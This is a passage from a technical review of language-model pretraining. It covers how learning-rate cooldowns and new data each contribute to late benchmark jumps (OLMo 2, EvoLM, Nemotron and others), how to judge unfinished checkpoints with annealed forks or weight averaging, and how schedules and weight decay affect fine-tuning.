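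*MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, treats a similar drop in loss as a natural result of the data alone. The mix for the final stage of training contained 30% high-quality text. But the learning rate also fell to zero over the last tenth of training, which normally lowers the loss even without new data. The better text may well have helped, but only a cooldown on the old data would show by how much.

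### One checkpoint, seven cooldowns

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. OLMo 2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their data, code and checkpoints. The developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly all from web pages. From the resulting checkpoint they ran seven cooldowns, each lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens. Only the data differed between them, and one kept the original mix. The table gives the main results, omitting two mixes with other web filters.

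| Data during the cooldown | Multiple-choice average | Written-answer average | MMLU | Maths sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooldown | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web and instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web and maths | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Filtered web, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

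The maths score is based on 200 questions from GSM8K. On the original data, the cooldown raised the multiple-choice average by 4.4 points and MMLU by 2.0, but lowered the maths score by 1.5 points, or three questions. Adding maths data to the filtered web text raised the maths score from 28.5 to 52.0, a gain of 47 questions.

The cooldown on the original mix produced 72% of the multiple-choice average gain seen with the cooldown on filtered web and maths, and 80% of the MMLU gain. It produced only 20% of the gain on written answers and none of the gain in maths. A single late stage can therefore produce one jump that comes mostly from the learning rate and another that comes mostly from the data.

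The size of each effect is less certain. With 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 3 points, so the small fall in maths is not evidence that the cooldown did harm. The rise to 52.0 is far too large to be chance. The comparison has no run that continued on the old data without a cooldown, but the extra 50 billion tokens probably contributed little by themselves, because they added only about 1% to the run.

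A more important limit is that the cooldown started from a low learning rate. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model followed a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens, and by 4 trillion the learning rate had already fallen to about a fifth of its peak. The scores in the table's first row therefore probably already include much of the benefit of lowering it. A cooldown from the full peak, like SmolLM2's, could raise scores more.

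A jump in maths scores need not come from mathematical text, since the mix with instructions but no dedicated maths sources reached 46.0. The maths mix also dropped most of the computer code that made up 19% of the filtered-web mix, so the gain to 52.0 reflects more than one change in the data.

Walsh and colleagues then tested individual maths sources in much smaller cooldowns. One used only 576 million tokens, 35% of them maths. The maths score rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while MMLU moved from 59.8 to 60.1. At the main run's batch size, those tokens make up about 140 steps, so the rise would look vertical on an ordinary plot.

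Another pair of small cooldowns used synthetic word problems from the same collection. The model scored 25.0 on the maths sample when the solutions were written as annotated program code, and 65.5 when the problems and solutions were rewritten as ordinary language. The learning rate fell in both runs, so that can't explain the difference. The run with the rewritten text used twice as many tokens, but the extra length is unlikely to explain it either, given how quickly the 576-million-token run improved.

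### What a reader of the curve would conclude

The cooldown for the finished OLMo 2 models used a new data mix, about half of which was filtered web text. In the mix for the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, another 21% was maths and 17% was instruction data. The scores below are from before and after the whole stage.

| Parameters | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
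| 1 billion | 26.9 | 44.3 | 3.3 | 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 59.8 | 63.7 | 24.1 | 67.5 |
| 13 billion | 63.4 | 67.5 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 billion | 72.9 | 74.9 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

After 4 trillion tokens, the smallest model scored barely above chance on MMLU and solved almost no GSM8K word problems. After another 50 billion, it scored 44% on both benchmarks. The curve alone could mislead a reader into thinking that a model this size needs 4 trillion tokens to gain these abilities. Extrapolating the GSM8K gain would be even more misleading, since at that rate the model would answer every question correctly after another 70 billion tokens.

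The new data are a more likely cause of the GSM8K jump than the cooldown. They included the benchmark's own training questions and synthetic problems modelled on GSM8K, whereas cooling down the 7-billion-parameter model without changing the data had not improved its maths. If so, the timing of the jump mostly reflects when the developers chose to introduce the new data. A similar rise might well have appeared at 2 trillion tokens if they had introduced them then.

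The cause of the MMLU jump is harder to identify. A cooldown on the original data gave the 7-billion-parameter model 2 points, but that model was already far above chance. The 1-billion model could have gained more if the cooldown pushed its loss below the kind of threshold Du and colleagues found. It could also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions from the instruction data. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 26.1 to 51.3, while its score on HellaSwag, where it already did well, rose only from 67.5 to 69.5. Both explanations fit these results, and a cooldown of the 1-billion model on its original data would help distinguish them.

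For each of the three larger models, Walsh and colleagues also ran several cooldowns and averaged the resulting weights. In tests on six data mixes, averaging the weights from three cooldowns raised the multiple-choice average by 0.3 to 2.0 points over the best single model. Part of the larger models' gain in the table may therefore come from weight averaging rather than from the cooldown or the data.

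### Before-and-after scores from other models

Hägele and colleagues kept the data the same throughout when they trained their 1-billion-parameter model on web text. Scores on some benchmarks rose as the cooldown began, much as the loss dropped, but others did not, and they could not say why. In their loss experiments, a cosine schedule gave a lower loss when the learning rate ended near zero than when it ended at 10% of its peak. Yet the 1-billion model's benchmark average was 45.88 when the rate ended at zero and 46.26 when it ended at 10%. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a lower loss will raise every score.

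*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained together over the internet, earning rewards for the computing power they contributed. It reports the model's scores immediately before and after a final training stage of 14.2 billion tokens. At first glance, this looks like a similar test at a much larger scale.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
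|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 |

The rise of 4.6 points on MMLU is too large to be chance, but several of the falls are tiny. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a fall of 0.4 points is two questions. The main run used web text, while the final stage used about 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code and 13% maths, with only a quarter from the old data. Lidin and colleagues had also lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, then raised it again before the final decay. The table shows the combined effect of the new data and the learning-rate changes, so its MMLU gain can't be attributed to the cooldown alone.

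A controlled comparison from the Index model suggests how much of such a gain could come from instruction data. Li and colleagues ran two 50,000-step cooldowns from the same checkpoint. Both used natural text with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and in one of them instructions made up 7% of the data. The instructions raised MMLU from 43.75 to 51.21 and GSM8K from 12.81 to 28.89, but HellaSwag fell from 63.21 to 57.80. Scores rose sharply at the start of both cooldowns, which could be due to the learning rate or to the books and papers, since even the cooldown without instructions changed the data mix.

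### How a cooldown weakens the data that arrives with it

The effects of the cooldown and the new data do not simply add up, because the learning rate also determines how much the model learns from each batch. In a linear cooldown to zero, the second half of the tokens accounts for a quarter of the cooldown's summed learning rate and the last tenth for only 1%, so data that arrives near the very end hardly changes the weights.

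In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how the cooldown changes the benefit of training on the best data last. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of web text, either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest quality. Both orders contained the same documents, so any difference came from when the model saw them. At a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text. This advantage shrank as they lengthened the cooldown from nothing to 6%, 18% and 37% of training, and as they lowered the final learning rate.

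Their explanation is that a falling learning rate reduces the harm from noisy gradients but also reduces how much the model learns from the useful signal in them, just when the best data arrives. One of their remedies is to stop the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate. Another is to keep the learning rate constant and average the weights of the last few checkpoints, which removes noise without shrinking the steps. Combining sorted data with a moderate decay and checkpoint averaging improved the mean benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with the usual decay. *Puro-2B* describes a version of the averaging remedy, in which its developers resumed training from a late checkpoint at a fixed learning rate and averaged six checkpoints from the continuation.

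The best time to introduce high-quality data may even be well before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) proposes finding it by computing the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the original order. A low loss marks a stretch of training that the final model still reflects strongly. In experiments that inserted the same high-quality data into a different tenth of each run, the best result came from the tenth where the loss curve was lowest. The curve's shape depends on the weight decay and batch size as well as the learning rate, so two runs with identical learning-rate schedules can benefit differently from the same late data.

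The strongest evidence of this kind comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which shows that the learning-rate schedule can change which way of using the data is better. Its main model had 630 million parameters and had already been trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained it on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text that they could place at any point. At a constant learning rate, loss on mathematical text was lowest when they saved all the maths for a final stage with no web text. When the learning rate fell throughout the additional training, introducing the maths earlier and mixing it with web text worked better.

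They also varied when the cooldown began. In all 19 sets of runs, it was best to bring in the maths at a high learning rate and lower the rate only in the last 10% to 40% of the period with maths. Starting the cooldown when the maths arrived, as many developers do, was never best. It still beat having no cooldown for the 630-million-parameter model, but for a 2.99-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights on each token, it gave a higher loss on mathematical text than no cooldown. These results concern loss, and benchmark scores could behave differently.

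### A two-by-two design

To separate the two causes, developers can start from one checkpoint and train four branches for the same number of tokens.

| | Learning rate held constant | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | neither change | cooldown only |
| **New data** | data only | both changes |

If the main run follows a cosine schedule, "constant" means holding the learning rate at its value when the branches start. All four branches should inherit the same optimizer state and use the same batch size and context length. Branches with the same data should see it in the same order. Developers should also compare models without weight averaging, because averaging in only one branch adds another possible cause of any difference between branches.

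Each branch then needs the same tests, including the loss on fixed samples of both old and new text. The loss on old text is especially useful because a cooldown normally lowers it, whereas moving training towards specialised data tends to raise it. If it falls clearly in the new-data branch, the cooldown is probably the cause.

The four branches of a 50-billion-token stage use 200 billion tokens, or 5% of the tokens in a run like OLMo 2's. Running each branch three times would raise that to 15%. Smaller branches use far fewer tokens. The 19 small maths cooldowns that Walsh and colleagues ran used 130 billion altogether. If a developer has enough compute for only one branch beyond the planned stage, the most useful one is usually the cooldown on the old data, because it shows how much of the jump would have happened without the new data.

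Published work covers parts of this design. OLMo 2 includes the cooldown with old and new data, but no run with new data at a constant learning rate. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that such runs are feasible on a large scale. Its 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 2 trillion tokens in pretraining and 500 billion in mid-training under several schedules, including one without decay.

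In the Index report, Li and colleagues compared cosine with constant-then-cooldown schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last tenth of training. The constant-then-cooldown run with curated data scored best, at 38.10. Under cosine, the run with curated data scored slightly below the run without it. They suspect that the cosine schedule's learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt. Their explanation agrees with the work on data order, but both schedules lower the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show what the data would do without a cooldown.

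Each branch needs repeated runs because the differences between branches are often small. If scores vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 1 point and each branch has three repeats, the difference between two branches' average scores has a standard error of 0.8 points. A gain like OLMo 2's 2.0 points on MMLU would stand out, but a gain of 1 point would not. The repeats should use different data orders, and the report should include the spread in their scores. The limited number of test questions also adds noise, which repeated training can't remove, so a 200-question test can reliably detect only large effects.

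### Reading an interaction

An interaction means that the effect of the cooldown depends on the data. With $s$ for the score of each branch, its size is

$$I = (s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{data}}) - (s_{\text{cooldown}} - s_{\text{neither}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cooldown on new data, and the second is its effect on old data. If $I$ is close to zero, the effects of the cooldown and the new data add up, and each has a definite share of the jump. If it isn't, the shares depend on which change we count first. The 72% figure for OLMo 2's multiple-choice gain counts the cooldown first. Without a run on new data at a constant learning rate, we can't know what the share would be if we counted the data first.

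In a made-up example, a model scores 5% with neither change, 10% with only the cooldown, 20% with only the new data and 40% with both. The cooldown adds 5 points on the old data and 20 on the new, so the interaction is 15 points. But the cooldown doubles the score in both cases, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale. Two independent improvements in loss would produce this pattern for answers of several tokens, where the probability of success depends exponentially on the loss. The 15-point interaction therefore doesn't show that the cooldown helped the model absorb the new data.

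An interaction measured in percentage points should therefore also be checked in loss or the log probability of the right answer, especially when scores are near chance. If three branches score 25% on a four-option test and the branch with both changes scores 40%, each change may have brought the model part of the way to a threshold that neither reached alone.

If one data mix does better at a constant learning rate and the other does better with a cooldown, no change of scale can remove the interaction. The experiments with the placement of mathematical text showed this kind of reversal in the loss.

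A negative interaction, where the cooldown and the new data together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, has at least two common explanations. The score may be near its maximum, or the falling learning rate may have kept the model from learning much from the new data. The second explanation can be tested with another branch that introduces the new data at the same point but holds the learning rate high for the first 60% to 80% of the stage before lowering it to the same final value. If the score improves by more than the spread between repeats, the original cooldown started too early.

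Developers also need twice as many repeats to measure the interaction as precisely as either effect alone. The interaction combines four scores, while each effect alone is the difference between two, so the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large when the runs vary independently. With three repeats per branch and a standard deviation of 1 point, that error is 1.15 points.

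## Judging an unfinished model by its checkpoints

Developers can use the four-branch design to explain a jump after it has happened, but they often have to judge a model sooner. Partway through a long run, with the learning rate still at its peak, they may have to decide whether the model justifies the rest of its budget or whether it already has an ability that calls for safety tests. If they test the latest checkpoint, its score will usually be lower than that of a finished model trained on the same number of tokens, and for some abilities it may be only half as high.

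### Why a checkpoint understates the model

A checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run has seen as much text as a run that ended there, but its learning rate is still high, so its loss is higher than it would be after a cooldown.

Under cosine decay, the shortfall depends on how long the developers planned the run to be. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* compares cosine schedules of several lengths and shows that, at any given step count, the run whose schedule ended there had the lowest perplexity. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, call the line through those end points the cosine envelope. At intermediate token counts, checkpoints from one long cosine run have a clearly higher loss than the envelope. Ranking two runs by their raw checkpoints can even give the wrong order if their schedules differ.

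*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, shows roughly how large the shortfall is. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a constant learning rate to the end, and again with a linear cooldown to zero over the last quarter of the run. Without the cooldown, the final loss was 0.071 nats higher for the smaller model, close to the 0.065 nats in the worked example, and 0.114 nats higher for the larger one. The average score on seven question-answering and common-sense tests was only 0.5 and 0.8 points lower, respectively. A raw checkpoint seems a tolerable guide on tests like these, but tests that require the model to write out a solution can give a very different result.

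### Full runs against checkpoints of a longer run

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models, one on 20 billion tokens and the other on 40 billion, each with a complete cosine schedule. They compared these with checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning (further training on 100,000 example questions with good answers). The table shows general accuracy before fine-tuning. It also shows the share of MATH problems at the two easiest levels that each model solved after fine-tuning, both in a single try and at least once in 16 tries.

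| Model | General accuracy | Level 1, one try | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one try | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

At 40 billion tokens, the general scores differ by a third of a point, but the checkpoint solves about half as many of the easiest problems within 16 tries.

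By the usual measure, summed learning rate, the checkpoint had trained about 45% more than the full run. Warmup took a tenth of every run, and at 40 billion tokens the long run's learning rate was still at 94% of its peak, while the full run's had fallen to 10%. The checkpoint's weights had moved further but had not yet had the low learning rate they need to settle.

Level 1 of the MATH test has 437 problems, so the single-try scores at 40 billion tokens correspond to 13 problems versus 6, a gap that could be chance. The gap within 16 tries, 78 problems versus 41, is too large to come from the choice of questions alone. Luck in training could still explain part of it, because the comparison has only one pair of models at each length. The 40-billion checkpoint also did worse than the 20-billion one within 16 tries, at both levels. Twice as much training should not halve an ability, and the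 learning rate was near its peak at both points, so something other than the schedule must be moving these scores by several points.

Qi and colleagues name data repetition as a cause, along with the missing learning-rate decay. Repetition probably matters little, since their settings list a single pass through the data and the corpus holds about 1.3 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning learning rate is a more serious confound, because they used the same one for all four models and a checkpoint from the high-rate part of a run may need a different one.

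### Giving a checkpoint its own cooldown

The most direct remedy is an annealed fork, cooled down on the same data as the main run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used such forks to measure how the length of pretraining affects later learning. They trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and forked it at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They lowered each fork's learning rate linearly to zero over 5 billion tokens, then gave it one round of supervised fine-tuning on about 860,000 solved problems and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's attempts that reach the right answer. Forks with a lower pretraining loss ended with higher scores, and those that had pretrained longer also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

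The 14 cooldowns took 70 billion tokens, 35% as many as the main run. Training 14 separate models to evenly spaced lengths over the same range would have taken about 1.5 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as the main run and cooldowns combined.

A fork's main error comes from the extra training it gets during the cooldown. The first fork was trained on 10 billion tokens before the cooldown and 5 billion during it, so it should count as a 15-billion-token model. In the EvoLM runs, doubling the data from 20 to 40 billion tokens raised general accuracy by about 3 points. At that rate, 50% more data would add nearly 2 points even without a cooldown. For the last fork, the cooldown added only 2.5% more data.

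A cooldown can also be too short. Hägele and colleagues found that, for a 124-million-parameter model, the benefit of a longer cooldown levelled off at about 20% of the run. In a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps, or 5%, almost matched a cosine schedule. They suggest that the number of steps may matter as well as the percentage. Shen and colleagues cooled their forks down for about 2,400 steps, so the later forks may still slightly understate the model's capability.

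This design is careful, but Shen and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the cooldown text. In one place they describe it as the same corpus as the main run, and in another as text only from Dolma3, a general collection that supplied 30% of the main run's text. Comparisons among the forks should hold because every fork received the same treatment, but a difference between a fork and its raw checkpoint could partly reflect a change in data.

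For very large models, even a few forks take a lot of computation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its developers estimate that four forks, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of half a trillion, would have used 4 trillion tokens, or about 16% of the pretraining computation. They averaged checkpoints instead.

### Averaging recent checkpoints

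Averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints requires no extra training, and some algebra shows why it resembles a cooldown. Let $\theta_0$ be the oldest checkpoint in the window and $\Delta_j$ the change in the weights between checkpoints $j-1$ and $j$. The average of all $K+1$ checkpoints is

$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{K+1-j}{K+1}\,\Delta_j.$$

Averaging five checkpoints keeps 80% of the change from the first to the second, then 60%, 40% and 20% of the later changes. A linear cooldown shrinks the training steps in much the same pattern. *WSM* (2025) uses this similarity to convert any cooldown shape into a set of unequal averaging weights. The match is only approximate, because a real cooldown computes each gradient from a less noisy position, whereas the average reuses changes from the noisy path.

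Averaging over a longer window reduces noise, but the result represents an older model, from the middle of the window. If the checkpoints scatter independently around the floor, averaging $k$ of them divides the extra loss by $k$. In the worked example, if the whole 0.065 nats came from scatter, averaging eight checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would leave 0.008 nats of extra loss and add another 0.004 because the average lags 3,500 steps behind. That would recover about four-fifths of the benefit of a cooldown. Real checkpoints are partly correlated, especially if they are close together, so the actual gain should be smaller.

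Hägele and colleagues tested checkpoint averaging on a 210-million-parameter model. They averaged the weights over windows of 500 steps and combined these averages into longer windows. Windows of up to 2,500 steps worked best. At a constant learning rate, averaging lowered the loss substantially, but not as far as a real cooldown did. Averaging worked better on a cosine run, where the averaged checkpoints largely matched the loss of completed shorter cosine runs.

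Meterez and colleagues report a closer match at a constant rate. In their models of 150 and 300 million parameters, a single long run with averaging closely followed the cosine envelope, even though they had tuned a separate cosine run for every length. This result differs less from that of Hägele and colleagues than it seems to. Meterez and colleagues chose settings that did well across the whole run and could keep several running averages over different timescales, while Hägele and colleagues applied averaging to a run with ordinary settings. A close match may also include a small gap. In theory, whether a constant rate with averaging is enough depends on the data. For linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, Meterez and colleagues proved that it is enough in some cases, but that in others the learning rate must also fall gradually to reach the best possible rate of improvement.

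At larger scales, averaging has done at least as well. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes continuing a run for 250 billion tokens in two ways, once at a constant learning rate and once with cosine decay. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above the decaying run early on and about the same later. The later comparison is the useful one, because early on the decaying run had not yet lowered its learning rate very far and was a poor guide to a finished model.

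The Nemotron developers saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged the last 5, 10 or 20. While the learning rate was constant, the best of these three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from picking the highest of three noisy scores, which is usually above their true average. The gap shrank during the 5-trillion-token cooldown, and by the end the scores were nearly equal. In tests on a smaller model, averages that imitated a cooldown of half a trillion tokens beat the real cooldown, but those that imitated 1 or 1.5 trillion did not.

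Averaging earlier checkpoints also cannot estimate the effect of new data, because those checkpoints have seen only the old mix. In the Nemotron run, the developers switched to higher-quality text at 20 trillion tokens, exactly when the cooldown began, so an average of checkpoints from before that point would estimate only the effect of lowering the learning rate.

Averaging checkpoints also steadies the curve, which helps anyone looking for jumps. *MaP* (2025) reports sharp drops and surges in the raw scores of models trained on mathematics and code, even late in training. Averaging 4 to 8 checkpoints, spaced 12.5 billion tokens apart, made the scores on most benchmarks more stable. A rise in the raw curve that disappears in the averaged curve was probably noise. But eight such checkpoints span 87.5 billion tokens, so the average may show a real jump late or spread it out.

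Once the learning rate has fallen, little noise is left for averaging to remove. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) supports this. It tested 22 averages of checkpoints from the cooldown and found small gains in German but no decisive improvement.

The benefit of averaging checkpoints may also fade after fine-tuning. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) followed a model as it was trained to handle longer texts at a constant learning rate. Averaging the last four checkpoints improved its long-text scores. The averaged model led the raw checkpoint by 0.51 points on four benchmarks after both were fine-tuned on 2.1 billion tokens, and by 0.15 points after they were fine-tuned to act as agents. The researchers therefore use averages to monitor the run and continue training from the raw checkpoint.

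### When a better base model fine-tunes worse

Forks and averages estimate how good the base model (the model before fine-tuning) would be. Most people use a fine-tuned model, and the base model with better scores does not always become the better fine-tuned model.

Yano and colleagues tested this with their 1- and 8-billion-parameter models, trained on 350 and 500 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each at a range of learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ and kept the rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges how well the answers follow instructions. The last column averages AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

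| Parameters | End of the schedule | Base loss | Base average | Fine-tuned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | constant | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion | cooldown to 10% of peak | 2.364 | 58.2 | 54.1 |
| 1 billion | cooldown to zero | 2.360 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion | constant | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion | cooldown to 10% of peak | 2.011 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion | cooldown to zero | 2.005 | 67.1 | 53.6 |

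At both sizes, the model without a cooldown was the worst of the three before fine-tuning and the best afterwards. It also beat models with cosine and linear schedules. The order was the same after 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and when Yano and colleagues added a mid-training stage. With that stage, models trained at a constant learning rate throughout scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than the best alternative.

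The constant-rate models' leads are small and depend on the test. Their higher averages came from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.7 with a cooldown to zero and 42.7 without one, so the cooled-down model would still be the better one to test for factual knowledge.

Yano and colleagues explain the reversal by sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards around the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the original text rises by approximately

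$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature. In a sharper place, the same change in the weights therefore destroys more of what the model knew. The models that lowered their learning rate ended two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate one. Across the seven schedules at 1 billion parameters, sharpness and fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

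*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* adds evidence from more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs on smaller models, with 20 to 150 million parameters. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained with a constant-then-cooldown schedule forgot less of the original training text than models trained with a cosine schedule, and longer cooldowns made forgetting worse. A direct test in a larger model was inconclusive. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports two short runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one that lowered it after 1,000 steps. The expected rise in sharpness did not appear clearly, and the researchers suspect that 2,000 steps were too few and that a change of data disturbed the result.

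### The Marin result and the fine-tuning rate

Marin, an open project for training language models, seemed to find the opposite of what Yano and colleagues found. Its 8-billion-parameter model had good benchmark scores and a decent loss, but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that worked well for other models. A much higher fine-tuning learning rate fixed many of the problems, as did some corrections to the conversation format.

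To find the cause, the Marin team trained three models of 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each in *Experiment 950*. The first model's learning rate peaked at $10^{-3}$ and stayed high for longer than in the other two, which used cosine schedules with peaks of $10^{-3}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. All three finished with similar losses, but the first had the largest weights. Over four rounds of fine-tuning with the fixed recipe, it averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval, against 0.88 for the cosine model with the same peak and 1.10 for the one with the lower peak. The gap is less than 2 standard errors for the model with the same peak and about 3.5 for the one with the lower peak. All of these scores are very low.

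Marin's explanation is that a high learning rate leaves the model with larger weights, which need larger updates to change the model's behaviour. This also accounts for most of the conflict with Yano and colleagues, who searched for the best fine-tuning rate separately for each model. Their constant-rate models needed $3\times10^{-4}$, while most of the others did best at $10^{-4}$. Using the lower rate for every model would have put the constant-rate ones at a disadvantage.

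The same problem may have affected the EvoLM comparison. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all their 1-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the best fine-tuning rate for the constant-rate model of that size was 30 times as high. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, so their best rates may differ. Still, the checkpoint may have done poorly on MATH partly because fine-tuning at such a low rate barely changed it. Repeating the comparison at several fine-tuning rates would show how much of the gap remains.

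### More training can also make a model harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning for instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint, so the decline did not come from using the same rate for all of them. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

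All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had both trained longer and reached a lower learning rate. Either difference could have made it more fragile. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this confound and removed it in a second experiment. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine schedule down to zero. On several tasks, the longest-trained models were still worse after fine-tuning than models with less training. Overtraining can therefore do harm without any difference in the schedule, at least in very small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

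EvoLM shows a milder version in larger models that had all completed their schedules. The 1-billion-parameter models were tested after further training on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Within 16 tries, they solved 65.3% of problems outside mathematics when pretrained on 80 billion tokens, 64.9% on 160 billion and 62.6% on 320 billion. The longest-trained model did best in mathematics, the focus of the later training.

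This can be reconciled with the results of Shen and colleagues, whose forks gained from every extension of pretraining. Their longest run had about 135 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B had about 3,000 when its decline appeared. They also tested the skill that the later training had targeted. Their forks differed only in the length of pretraining, and under those conditions the base loss predicted later performance well. It is a less reliable predictor when the schedules differ, as Yano and colleagues found, or when weight decay differs.

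### Weight decay and later learning

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied only the strength of weight decay used in pretraining. They define plasticity as how well a model learns from further training. They fine-tuned each model on six kinds of reasoning task and compared the weight decay that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning with the one that gave the best scores after it.

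| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for base loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual weight decay is 0.1. In four of the five cases, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest base-model loss. The last row is the most relevant to modern models, which train for a long time relative to their size. In that case, a developer who chose by base-model loss would keep 0.1 and get a model that learned less well during fine-tuning.

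Going by Marin's account of large weights, stronger weight decay in pretraining may help because it keeps the weights smaller. That is unlikely to be the only reason, since stronger decay still helped when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. They also found that with stronger weight decay in pretraining, simple classifiers could identify topics and sentiment more accurately from the model's internal activity, and the model fitted its training text less tightly.

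It is uncertain how widely the advice applies. The weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training lengthened from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter, and SmolLM2 was trained on more than 6,000 tokens per parameter. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), Han and colleagues list much larger models and models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning among the open questions.

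### Measuring what a model could be made to do

An annealed fork on the planned data is the best test of how good the base model would be at the end of its run. Between forks, an average of recent checkpoints is a substitute that takes little compute. Finding out what a model could be made to do requires fine-tuning.

The test should start from both the raw checkpoint and an annealed fork, because the evidence conflicts on which learns better. Each needs its own search over fine-tuning learning rates. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, the best rates ranged from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$ across models, so a single standard recipe could easily miss the best rate for a given model. If the best rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search range was too narrow.

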